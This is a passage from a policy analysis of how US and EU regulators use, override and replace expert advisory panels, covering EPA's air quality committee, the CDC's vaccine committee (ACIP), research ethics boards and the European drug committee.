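| License renewals | Required | Only if the commissioners ask | Only if the commissioners ask |
| Studies the committee starts itself | Allowed | Need the commissioners' approval | Only if the commissioners ask |

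The bill would make a required consultation optional. The FDA already has wide discretion over which drugs to send to a committee, and the number it sent fell sharply between 2010 and 2021. The NRC might use its discretion better, since it deals with far fewer applications and each one attracts more attention. But the commissioners would be under pressure to meet an 18-month deadline, and they could avoid an awkward public letter from the committee by not consulting it.

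The bill would let members propose a subject for review but forbid them to act on the proposal unless the commissioners specifically request it. Harshbarger's office argues that letting the committee identify safety issues and recommend them for review strengthens its independence. Current law, however, directs the committee to advise on reactor hazards without waiting for an invitation. Under the bill, the commissioners would also choose the committee's chair, whom the members now elect.

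## Air quality standards: a regulator that must explain its departures

The House bill on reactor safety would let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide when to hear from its experts. By contrast, Congress has required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1977 to consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) on national air pollution limits and to explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

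### What the Clean Air Act requires

EPA sets limits for six common pollutants, including fine particles and ozone. A primary limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", while a secondary limit protects things like crops and visibility. Because these are safety standards, the committee recommends a number or a range instead of voting yes or no on a product application.

EPA's administrator appoints the committee's seven members, who review the science every five years. If a proposed limit "differs in any important respect" from their recommendations, EPA must explain why, both then and in the final rule. Judges can strike down a limit if they find EPA's decision arbitrary.

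The Act restricts which reasons EPA can give. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets a limit. States can consider cost later, when they plan how to meet the limit. An official who thinks the committee's recommended limit would cost too much to meet therefore has to accept it or find an objection based on health.

| Decision | Committee's advice | EPA's limit | Result in court |
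|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 (annual) | 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic meter | 15 | Sent back, but left in force |
| Ozone, 2008 | 60 to 70 parts per billion | 75 | Upheld |
| Fine particles, 2020 (annual) | No consensus | 12 | No ruling, case on hold since 2021 |
| Fine particles, 2024 (annual) | 8 to 10 (majority), 10 to 11 (minority) | 9 | Upheld |

The decisions of 2006 and 2008 were permissive overrides, because EPA allowed more pollution than the committee had advised.

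### Fine particles, 2006: an explanation that failed

Fine particles are specks no more than 2.5 micrometers across, which come mainly from burning fuel in vehicles, power plants and homes. Researchers have linked them to early death, heart disease and weaker lungs. EPA has two primary limits for them. The annual limit caps the average concentration over a year, and the daily limit caps concentrations on the worst days.

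In 2006 EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic meter but kept the annual limit at 15. It relied on two large studies of long-term exposure, in which the average concentration was about 18, and reasoned that 15 was low enough. The committee had also considered three studies of short-term exposure, in Phoenix, in California's Santa Clara County, and in eight Canadian cities, where researchers had found harm even though the annual average was below 15. EPA did not dispute those findings but replied that it was "more appropriate" to use short-term studies for the daily limit.

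The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to the national limits, found that reply inadequate in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009). The judges pointed out that EPA had used short-term studies to set the annual limit in 1997 and had not properly explained why those studies no longer mattered.

EPA also had not shown that the daily limit could deal with short-term exposure by itself. The committee had warned that some cities had fairly high pollution all year but rarely went above 35 in a day, so the daily limit would not make them clean up. EPA expected controls on the worst days to reduce pollution on ordinary days too, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But the improvement in those cities had probably come from controls on other pollutants.

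The judges also found a gap in EPA's reasoning that the committee had not raised. A study in Southern California had linked fine particles to slower lung growth in children at annual levels below 15 micrograms per cubic meter. EPA set it aside because it was the only study of its kind and covered one region. The judges thought this was too hasty, since a study of 24 cities had similar findings and children inhale more pollution for their weight than adults do.

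However, the court sided with EPA on a risk model that the committee considered reliable. The model had estimated that EPA's limits would leave about 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities, and that an annual limit of 12 might cut that number by 80 percent. EPA answered that nobody knew whether particles were harmless below some level, so the model would always predict fewer deaths from a lower limit. The judges accepted this answer because EPA had examined the model and given a real reason for not relying on it.

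The judges also held both sides to what they had put on the record before the decision. They refused to consider a new argument from EPA's lawyers about the short-term studies, and they ignored a letter that the committee had sent shortly after the administrator signed the rule. A panel that wants its objections to count in court therefore has to make them before the agency decides.

The judges sent the decision back to EPA but left the limit of 15 in force, because striking it down would have removed the protection it gave, "making the best an enemy of the good". EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, six years after the override. An agency that loses this kind of case can keep its decision in force until it writes a new one.

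### Ozone, 2008: an explanation that passed

Ozone forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, and it irritates the lungs and can make asthma worse. The limit dated from 1997 and was nominally 80 parts per billion, though rounding made it 84 in practice. To review it, EPA added specialists to the seven-member committee, forming a 23-member ozone panel. The panel unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70, but EPA chose 75.

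Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought the ozone health limit of 75 parts per billion was too strict, while other states and environmental groups sued because they thought it was too lax. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to that limit in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

EPA had given specific reasons to doubt the evidence at low concentrations. The most direct evidence came from experiments in which volunteers breathed ozone at 80 and 60 parts per billion, but at no level in between. Each experiment had only 30 subjects, and no more than six lost a tenth or more of their lung function at the lower level. One of the panel's scientists had called the amount of data "pitiful". EPA also had more than 250 studies of whole populations, but at low concentrations it could not be sure that ozone caused the harm rather than other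 pollutants in the same air.

The judges still saw a weakness in EPA's explanation, because the agency had cited declining certainty below 75 without saying how it judged the evidence at 70. They wrote that this omission would have been unacceptable if the panel had concluded, as a matter of science, that 70 was likely to harm people. EPA would then have had to explain why the evidence could not support the panel's confidence.

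But the judges could not tell whether the panel had reached that conclusion. The panel had written that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 70, but it had also acknowledged that scientists were uncertain which level would protect everyone. It might have found that people get ill at 70, or judged that the government should leave a wider margin in case they do. The court treated the recommendation as a judgment about margins, where "it is to EPA's judgment that we must defer".

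This distinction explains most of the difference between the two cases. In 2006, EPA accepted the committee's facts but failed to explain why those facts did not affect the annual limit. In 2008, EPA disputed how much the evidence could prove, and the committee had not said clearly enough what it thought the evidence proved.

The distinction between science and policy is sound, but it gives officials who dislike a panel's number a reason to describe a scientific dispute as a policy choice. The court limited this by requiring regulators to give scientific reasons for rejecting a scientific finding. That protects only panels that separate their findings from their policy advice. A panel could do so by first stating what harm it expects at each pollution level and how confident it is, then recommending a safety margin.

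The ruling also left EPA a wide choice. In a 2013 commentary on the case, Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus noted that nothing in the ruling suggests the judges would have rejected a limit of 70. EPA adopted that limit in 2015 and defended it in court by saying that clinical studies had shown effects below 75 and that it had followed the committee's advice.

### The secondary limits

EPA did worse in court on its secondary limits, losing on them in both cases. For fine particles, the committee wanted a separate limit to protect visibility, measured over a few hours around midday, when humidity distorts the view least. For ozone, nearly all the panel's members wanted a limit for plants based on total exposure over a season, and EPA agreed that this was the most relevant measure. Both times, EPA instead set the secondary limit equal to the primary one.

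EPA defended copying the health limit to protect visibility by estimating how many counties would fail each limit for fine particles. It estimated that 27 percent would fail the health limit and 24 percent would fail one of the limits in the committee's range, and concluded that the health limit protected visibility at least as well. The committee had already warned that the similarity was a "numerical coincidence", and most of the other limits in its range were much stricter.

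The judges sent both secondary limits back because EPA had never decided how much protection visibility or plants needed. Craig Oren, a law professor at Rutgers, thought this was the right result for ozone. He wrote in *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* that an agency can differ with its scientific advisers but has to provide "a rational explanation".

### Changing the advisers

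EPA must explain when it departs from its advisers' recommendations, but the administrator chooses those advisers. An administrator who expects unwelcome advice can appoint different advisers and may then have no departure to explain.

In October 2017 EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that people who depend on the agency's money cannot advise it independently. Critics replied that the rule removed many leading academic researchers but still allowed scientists with industry funding. A federal appeals court ruled against the policy in April 2020 because EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that grant holders could serve. Officials may therefore have to justify a rule about who can serve, even though the Clean Air Act's duty to explain departures from the panel's advice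 doesn't cover appointments.

A year after Pruitt's order, his successor, Andrew Wheeler, replaced most of the committee. He also disbanded the panel of about 20 specialists that was helping it review fine particles. EPA, which was trying to complete its review by the end of 2020, said the committee's seven members could do the work themselves and finish sooner. But in April 2019 the committee asked for the specialists back, or for a similar panel, because it lacked some of the expertise it needed. EPA gave it a pool of consultants instead.

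The dismissed specialists met on their own that October and recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10. Because they were no longer official advisers, EPA had no special duty to explain a departure from their advice. The official committee could not agree on whether to keep the limit at 12, and EPA kept it in December 2020. This did not override the committee, which had given no collective advice against keeping the limit. EPA therefore had less to explain than if the committee had shared the disbanded panel's view.

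President Biden's administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021 and appointed a new one that included two of the former members. The new committee unanimously concluded that 12 was too high. New appointments probably explain part of the change, but new research had also appeared. One of the two returning members had previously supported 12 and now opposed it, which is slight evidence that the science also persuaded people.

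On January 28, 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office, EPA again dismissed the whole committee. E&E News' *EPA fires science advisers* reported that the Biden administration had taken a similar approach and that EPA encouraged the dismissed members to reapply. According to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?*, a spokesperson said EPA wanted to "reverse the politicization" of the committee under Biden, a claim the dismissed chair disputed. EPA opened nominations for a new committee that May, and the health secretary replaced the government's vaccine panel a month later.

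Both administrations could plausibly argue that their predecessors had shaped the committee to suit themselves. But each dismissal makes the next one easier to justify. It also weakens the duty to explain departures from the committee's advice, because that duty is useful only if the official did not choose the advisers for their conclusions.

### The fight over the limit of 9

In 2024, following the Biden-era committee's advice, EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9. It had used the same kind of evidence in 2020 but judged it differently. The administrator then averaged the mean concentrations in the key American studies, got 13.5, and concluded that 12 was low enough. His successor set the 2024 limit just below 9.3, the lowest mean in any key study.

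Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. Under the second Trump administration, EPA first told the court that it would write a new rule, but in November 2025 it asked the judges to strike down the limit instead. Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that this would have avoided the usual rulemaking process. It would also have spared EPA from explaining, in a new rule, why it disagreed with a unanimous finding that the earlier limit of 12 was inadequate.

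To support its request, EPA argued that the Act requires a "thorough review" of the science before any change, and that its predecessors had only written a supplement to a 2019 assessment. It also argued that they should have considered the cost.

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected both arguments on June 26 and denied EPA's request. The judges held that the Act requires a full review only every five years and that EPA can act sooner on new evidence. Cost was irrelevant under the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling. The judges cited the committee's unanimous advice among EPA's good reasons for abandoning the 2020 decision, although EPA had since dismissed the committee.

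In August, industry groups and 25 states led by Kentucky and West Virginia asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*. The limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November.

EPA has been slow to apply the limit. It missed a February 2026 deadline to decide which areas meet the limit, a step that triggers cleanup plans in those that don't, and states and health groups sued. A federal court in California has ordered it to finish by February 6, 2027. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reported that EPA began the process in October while saying it did not believe the limit should be implemented. If EPA still wants a higher limit and the Supreme Court doesn't intervene, the agency will have to write a new rule, consult the committee it has chosen, and explain any important disagreement.

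## Vaccine advice: replacing the panel instead of overruling it

The air quality committee can require EPA to explain a decision, but it can't make the decision. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends how Americans should use vaccines, makes some decisions because Congress wrote its votes into the laws on who pays for vaccines. In 2021 a federal official overruled one of those votes within hours. In 2025 the health secretary dismissed every member of the committee and chose new ones.

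### What the committee's votes decide

The committee dates from 1964 and advises the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes its usual process. Working groups review the evidence on a vaccine, then the full committee weighs benefits and harms alongside matters such as cost and fairness, and votes in public. The CDC director then decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendation.

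Congress gave the committee more than an advisory role in 1993, when it created the Vaccines for Children program. The program buys vaccines for roughly half of the country's children, including those who are uninsured, on Medicaid or Native American. The health secretary must buy from a list the committee establishes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most private health plans to cover any vaccine with a committee recommendation "in effect", at no charge to the patient. Under the regulations, a recommendation takes effect when the CDC director adopts it. Coverage under Medicaid and veterans' benefits programs also depends on the CDC's schedules, according to Medical Economics (2026).

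| Decision | Effect of the committee's vote | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| What Vaccines for Children buys | Sets the list | Social Security Act, section 1928 (42 U.S.C. 1396s) |
| What private insurers must cover free | Triggers coverage once the CDC director adopts it | Public Health Service Act, section 2713 (42 U.S.C. 300gg-13) |
| What the CDC recommends to doctors | Advice only | Public Health Service Act, section 222 (42 U.S.C. 217a) |

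Requiring insurers to pay for a new vaccine therefore takes both the committee's vote and the director's signature. A health secretary who wants to remove a vaccine from the children's list needs a majority of the committee to agree.

### September 2021: the director adds a group the panel rejected

On September 22, 2021, the FDA authorized a booster dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for people aged 65 and over, for younger adults at high risk of severe illness, and for younger adults who were often exposed to the virus at work or where they lived. The vaccine committee voted the next day on who should get it. It voted 15 to 0 to recommend boosters for older people and nursing home residents, and by smaller majorities for people with underlying medical conditions. It voted 9 to 6 against boosters for people whose only risk was exposure, such as nurses, teachers and shop workers.

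Members who voted no thought the category was so broad that almost any adult could claim to qualify. Two doses still protected younger people well against severe illness, and the vaccine carried a small risk of heart inflammation, mainly in young men.

Shortly after midnight, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, accepted the committee's other recommendations and added the group it had rejected. She argued that in a pandemic her agency had to act on imperfect data, and that including these workers matched the FDA's authorization. She later said the decision had been close and denied overruling the committee.

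By the definition used for the drug cases, Walensky had overridden the panel, which had voted on the same question and the same evidence a few hours earlier. But it was a mild permissive override. The panel's majority was narrow, and the dispute was largely over whether to offer a low-risk shot when its benefit was uncertain, which is partly a value judgment. Walensky also published her reasons immediately.

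The reaction centered on politics. In August, before the FDA's or the CDC's panel had considered boosters for all adults, President Biden had announced that they would start the week of September 20. Two senior FDA vaccine officials had signed an article in *The Lancet* arguing that the general population did not yet need boosters. Critics therefore suspected that Walensky was trying to rescue a White House plan, while supporters pointed to hospital staff shortages.

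In October the committee voted 15 to 0 for a Moderna booster for the same groups, including people exposed at work, and in November it voted 11 to 0 to open boosters to all adults. These votes are only weak evidence that Walensky was right, because a different recommendation for Moderna in October would have created two sets of booster rules, and members had new data by November.

Walensky could easily override the committee because the law gave her the final say on advice to doctors, and because the government had bought all the doses and barred providers from charging patients. If insurers had been paying, her recommendation might not have obliged them to cover the extra group, since the coverage statute refers to the committee's recommendation.

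### June 2025: the secretary dismisses all 17 members

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the CDC, dismissed the whole committee on June 9, 2025. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, that it had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine", and that only a clean sweep would restore public trust. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that without the dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

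The evidence for conflicts of interest on the panel was weak by 2025. Researchers reported in *JAMA* that August that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Members with a conflict on a vaccine also abstained from votes on it. At least two of the people Kennedy appointed had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck.

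The committee had not been a rubber stamp either. In 2016 it voted against using the nasal spray flu vaccine because the spray had stopped working well, and in 2021 it voted against a booster that the White House wanted. Kennedy's concern about trust was more reasonable, since many Americans had lost confidence in the CDC during the pandemic. But by the fall of 2025, only about half of adults said they trusted the agency for reliable vaccine information, compared with 63 percent two years earlier. That decline had several causes, but replacing the panel had not reversed it.

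The point about 2028 is the most candid reason. Members' terms overlapped so that no single administration could quickly choose a majority, and the department treated this as a reason to end the terms. A new government can still fairly want some influence over a committee whose votes commit federal money. Senator Bill Cassidy, whose support Kennedy had needed for confirmation, had told the Senate that Kennedy promised to maintain the committee without changes.

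Two days later, Kennedy named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting. He added others over the following months. He also removed medical societies from the working groups that prepare the committee's votes, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

### The new panel's votes

| Meeting | Recommendation | Vote |
|---|---|---|
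| June 2025 | Stop using flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | 5–1, one abstention |
| September 2025 | Stop using the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot before age four | 8–3, one abstention |
| September 2025 | Make Covid vaccination an individual decision rather than routine | 12–0 |
| December 2025 | Do the same for the hepatitis B shot at birth, if the mother tests negative | 8–3 |

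In June the panel also voted 5 to 2 to back a new antibody to protect infants from RSV, a respiratory virus. The change to the combined shot was medically modest, because the CDC already preferred separate shots for young children, who have slightly more fever-related seizures after the combined one. Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* that the panel also postponed a vote on hepatitis B at its September meeting.

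The hepatitis B vote had the highest stakes. Since 1991, the CDC had recommended a dose for every newborn, because infants who catch the virus usually carry it for life. Most panel members argued that babies whose mothers test negative are at low risk. Pediatricians replied that tests miss some infections, some mothers are never tested, and babies can catch the virus from other people at home.

The September meeting also showed that the new members had much to learn about their powers. After voting against the combined shot for children under four, they voted to let the Vaccines for Children program keep buying it for that age group. Several members said they had not understood the question, and the panel reversed the second vote the next day.

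The panel's general recommendations still needed to be adopted by the CDC director. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as director in July 2025, and she held the job for less than a month. She testified to a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had told her to commit in advance to approving every recommendation from the new panel, whatever the evidence, and to dismiss career vaccine officials without cause. She said she refused, and the White House fired her. Kennedy told senators he had made no such demand. No record of the conversation has settled the matter, but three senior CDC officials resigned when she was removed, with similar complaints of political interference.

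Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, took over as acting director and adopted the panel's votes of September and December. The law makes insurance coverage depend on both the panel and the director, which is a useful check only if they can disagree. By the fall of 2025 Kennedy had appointed every voting member of the panel, and his deputy was deciding whether the CDC would adopt its votes.

### Changing the schedule without a vote

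Kennedy sometimes bypassed the panel, both before and after he replaced its members. In May 2025, before the dismissals, he ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On January 5, 2026, the health department cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Stays CDC’s Changes To Recommended Vaccine Schedule, Advisory Panel* (2026). The department argued that other wealthy countries recommend fewer. The panel Kennedy had chosen had not voted on the change.

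The government argued in *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the CDC can change its recommendations without consulting the committee. Walensky relied on much the same authority in 2021, but the committee had first met in public and voted, so anyone could see where she departed from it and ask why. The January 2026 decision was not an override, because there was no committee vote to compare it with.

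The department said insurers and federal programs would keep paying for all the vaccines it had moved out of the routine schedule. It would have needed the panel to end that coverage.

### The lawsuit and the empty committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and widened their case as the changes continued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled largely in their favor. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), he reviewed each member's qualifications and suspended 13 of Kennedy's 15 appointments, along with the January schedule and the panel's votes from three meetings.

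Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of balance. He found that Kennedy had replaced the members without the usual screening. Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* quotes him calling the January decision "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee". The medical groups could challenge the appointments because Kennedy had removed them from the working groups, which counted as a legal injury.

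The committee's powers nearly undermined the case, because the Act's guarantee of balance covers only panels that advise. In February Murphy had asked both sides whether the Act applied to the committee at all. His *Scheduling Order* (2026) cited *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, a 2025 ruling in which the Supreme Court said that a similar health panel had "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. To protect the committee, the medical groups had to play down its power. They answered that ACIP "remains a primarily advisory body", since its recommendations trigger coverage only when the CDC director adopts them. That is true of private insurance but harder to reconcile with the list for Vaccines for Children.

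The government appealed only the part of the ruling that blocked the appointments, not the suspension of the votes and schedule (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). That choice suggests that it cared more about controlling the membership than about any one decision, though it may also have appealed the part of the ruling that looked weakest. At the hearing on October 6, the chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block individual members. The government's lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because any new appointees might also need court approval. Raymond reported that the committee had already canceled two meetings and would probably cancel a third.

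When an advisory committee with legal powers stops meeting, its agency loses advice and also can't make the decisions that need the committee's vote. In *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, Stobbe reported for the Associated Press in September that the FDA had approved a new flu vaccine that did well in older adults, while the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. According to IDSA Reporter, Walensky, now at Harvard, told a conference that the committee could not consider an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, or any new coverage under Vaccines for Children. The standstill also protects existing vaccines, because nobody can take them off the children's list.

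The administration has meanwhile kept changing policy by other means. In June 2026 it issued a new charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and gave more weight to other ways of preventing disease. On August 10 President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. On September 23 the health department edited the CDC's Covid vaccine guidance for doctors, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*.

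Medical societies now publish their own vaccine schedules, much as hospitals and insurers made their own judgments about aducanumab. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this "a Band-Aid", because the societies lack the resources to replace the committee. They also have no legal power over what the government buys. In September 2025, the main association of health insurers promised to keep covering every vaccine the committee had recommended before that month, but only through the end of 2026. The health department is taking nominations for new committee members until December 31, so the committee's membership will still be unsettled at the start of 2027, and some insurance coverage may be too.

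### Does a stronger vote invite replacement?

An official gains more from choosing a panel's members when the panel's votes decide more. Kennedy's treatment of two vaccine panels fits this pattern. He replaced ACIP, whose votes affect insurance coverage, within four months of taking office. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which has no say over coverage, last met in 2024, and he was not looking for new members until August 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

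Officials also replaced members of the air quality committee and the FDA's peptide panel, although both only advise, because even advice can make a policy easier to defend. Legal power alone does not lead to replacement, since ACIP had its power over the children's list for 32 years before any secretary dismissed the whole committee. A powerful panel is at risk when an official rejects its members' view of the science and expects to keep losing votes.

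### What protects a panel's members

Fixed terms gave ACIP's members little protection. They served overlapping terms of up to four years, but under the government-wide regulation on advisory committees, whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time unless a statute or other founding rule provided otherwise. Overlapping terms therefore slow down only an official who waits for vacancies instead of dismissing members.

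A rule that allows removal only for cause is stronger. The FDA has adopted one for its panels but could repeal it. Congress gave members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission similar protection by law, but President Trump fired a commissioner anyway in 2025. The Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections for officials who exercise executive power.

In *Braidwood*, the Court upheld the other health panel's power partly because the health secretary could dismiss its members at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. Congress probably has more freedom to protect members of panels that only give advice, so secure seats are harder to provide on panels with binding votes, where members need them most.

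Having an outside body appoint the panel runs into the same problem. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, appoints the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, so a health secretary cannot replace its members. But the Supreme Court has long barred people whom Congress appoints from carrying out the law, and choosing which vaccines a federal program must buy probably counts as carrying out the law.

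Congress could instead let the secretary appoint and dismiss members but require replacements to come from lists prepared by outside scientific bodies. The president similarly chooses judges for the District of Columbia's local courts from lists of nominees. A secretary could still empty the panel but would gain much less, since the same bodies would nominate the next members.

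## Panels whose refusal is final or nearly so: research ethics boards and European drug approval

Congress gave the vaccine committee a binding vote over one list, but the health secretary could still choose who voted. Two other kinds of panel have more reliable power to block. A US research ethics board can stop a study, and no official at the university or hospital can overrule it. A European drug committee can in practice keep a medicine off the market across the European Union, although its opinions are formally only advice.

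### The rule for research ethics boards

In the United States, most medical research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. There are thousands of these boards, and universities and hospitals have traditionally run their own. To approve a study, a board has to find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given what the study might achieve, and that volunteers will get an adequate explanation of the study.

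Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, an institution's officials may reject a study that the ethics board has approved, but they "may not approve the research" without the board's approval. The FDA has the same rule for the trials it regulates (*Review by institution*, eCFR). A board that refuses a study must give the researcher its reasons and a chance to respond, but the same board considers the response.

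Research brings a university money and prestige, so its officials have an interest in approving it. This one-way veto prevents them from approving a study the board has rejected.

### Ellen Roche and the study nobody discussed

A veto protects people only if the panel examines what it approves. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study of how deep breaths relax the airways. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug that the FDA had never approved for inhalation. She died a month later, on June 2, as The New York Times (2001) reported.

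The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the federal agency that oversees these boards, wrote to Hopkins that neither the researchers nor the board at the university's Bayview hospital had found published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The agency also found that the researchers had bought the chemical with a label restricting it to laboratory use, which the board did not know, and that the consent form called it a "medication". The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, but the researchers did not report this promptly and kept giving the drug to others.

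The board had never discussed the study at a meeting, although the rules required it to. Hopkins's boards approved most new studies without individual discussion, and the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. The agency thought the members were sincere but probably overburdened, because two boards were too few for the amount of research at the medical school.

Hopkins said that neither the investigator nor the board had thought the study needed the FDA's permission, because it explored basic physiology and did not test a treatment (*How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded*, 2001). But its own investigation concluded that the board should not have approved the consent form.

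The board's power to refuse did not protect Roche, because the board lacked the information and discussion that might have led it to refuse. A purely advisory panel that had met and read the literature would have protected her better.

The agency suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins, according to *Healthy volunteer dies in asthma study*. Most of it could resume within about a week. Even so, other boards learned from the suspension that approving one bad study could halt research at a whole university, a risk they do not run by blocking a good one.

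### Inconsistency, delay and cost

Critics argue that the boards delay or block useful research for reasons that vary from board to board. British researchers have tested this by giving the same study to many committees. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent one application to 12 committees that did not know it was part of a comparison. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analyzed two official exercises that used real studies.

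| Study | Committees | Approved, or open to approval after changes | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies during blood transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a parent's bed | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the problem, because the committees could not question the researchers, who might have answered their objections. The first row is closer to real conditions. The trial compared two practices that British hospitals already used. All three refusals were about consent. The researchers planned to enroll babies unless their parents opted out, and one committee that refused thought it essential that parents sign an agreement either way, to make sure they understood.

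Trace and Kolstoe think some inconsistency between research ethics committees is probably inevitable, but the variation in the committees' reasons is harder to excuse. The committees raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine trial, and more than half of the committees agreed on only eight of them. When a panel only advises, an official can compare an odd recommendation with earlier ones and set it aside, but a veto makes an odd refusal final. A British study at several hospitals needs only one committee's approval, so its fate depends partly on which committee happens to review it.

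Where each hospital's board reviews the same study separately, the main drawback is delay. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, researchers who only wanted to observe patients with brain injuries waited a median of 114 days for approval, with a range of 1 to 535 days. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* reports that an Australian hand-hygiene study spent an estimated A$348,000, or 38 percent of its budget, on ethics and hospital approvals, which took 17 months longer than planned. One review body wanted 30 paper copies, more than 7,000 pages, though it knew that another had already approved the study. This was an extreme case, and the second project in the paper spent 2 percent of its budget on approvals.

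*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists harm to public health from unnecessary delays among the costs of review. This may be the largest of them, though nobody can measure it. For example, the trial on feeding premature babies aimed to prevent a gut disease that affects about 500 very premature babies a year in the UK and kills about a third of them. If the trial identified a better practice that prevented a tenth of these cases, each year of delay would mean about 50 more sick babies, about 17 of whom would die.

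### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that boards get blamed for delays that researchers cause. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 American hospitals took an average of 45 days to submit a study to their boards, which then approved it in 14 days. Boards also agree more often than the British exercises suggest. When researchers sent two studies to 35 boards for *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, none objected, though the decisions took from 0 to 130 days. But some boards are slow. In *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, the three slowest of 15 committees at American universities took a median of 57 days, and the others took 28.5.

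Staff who ran reviews for a network of American trials also object, in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, to judging boards only by efficiency. The objection is fair, because a board that approved everything within a day would look excellent on that measure. But the most important benefit of the boards is preventing injuries, and their defenders lack good evidence of how many they prevent, because no one can observe whether a study that never ran would have hurt anyone.

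Both sides can agree that repeating the review at every hospital adds little protection. According to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, Jerry Menikoff argued in 2010 that it may even reduce protection by spreading responsibility among many boards. Each board can assume that another has read the application carefully.

The United States now requires a single board to review most federally funded studies that run at several sites. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* describes this requirement and the worry that a distant board may not know local conditions. The change has been disappointing so far. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that many investigators felt it had shifted their paperwork or even increased it. In a 2026 survey, *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21 percent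 of researchers and 31 percent of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, but respondents disagreed about what should replace them.

### The European drug committee

One committee, the European Medicines Agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, judges new medicines for the whole European Union. This avoids conflicting answers from different boards. Each member government sends a delegate, and the delegates elect five more members for extra expertise, according to *Current european regulatory perspectives on insulin analogues*. Teams at national drug regulators assess the evidence for the committee. The committee therefore does the work that the United States divides between FDA reviewers and an outside panel, and most of its members are regulators themselves.

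The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legal decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the steps:

1. The committee gives its opinion within 210 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions.
2. After a negative opinion, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days to submit its grounds. The committee then has 60 days to reconsider.
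3. The Commission drafts a decision within 15 days of receiving the final opinion. If it departs from the opinion, it must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences".
4. National governments normally have 22 days to comment. If they raise important new scientific questions, the application goes back to the agency.

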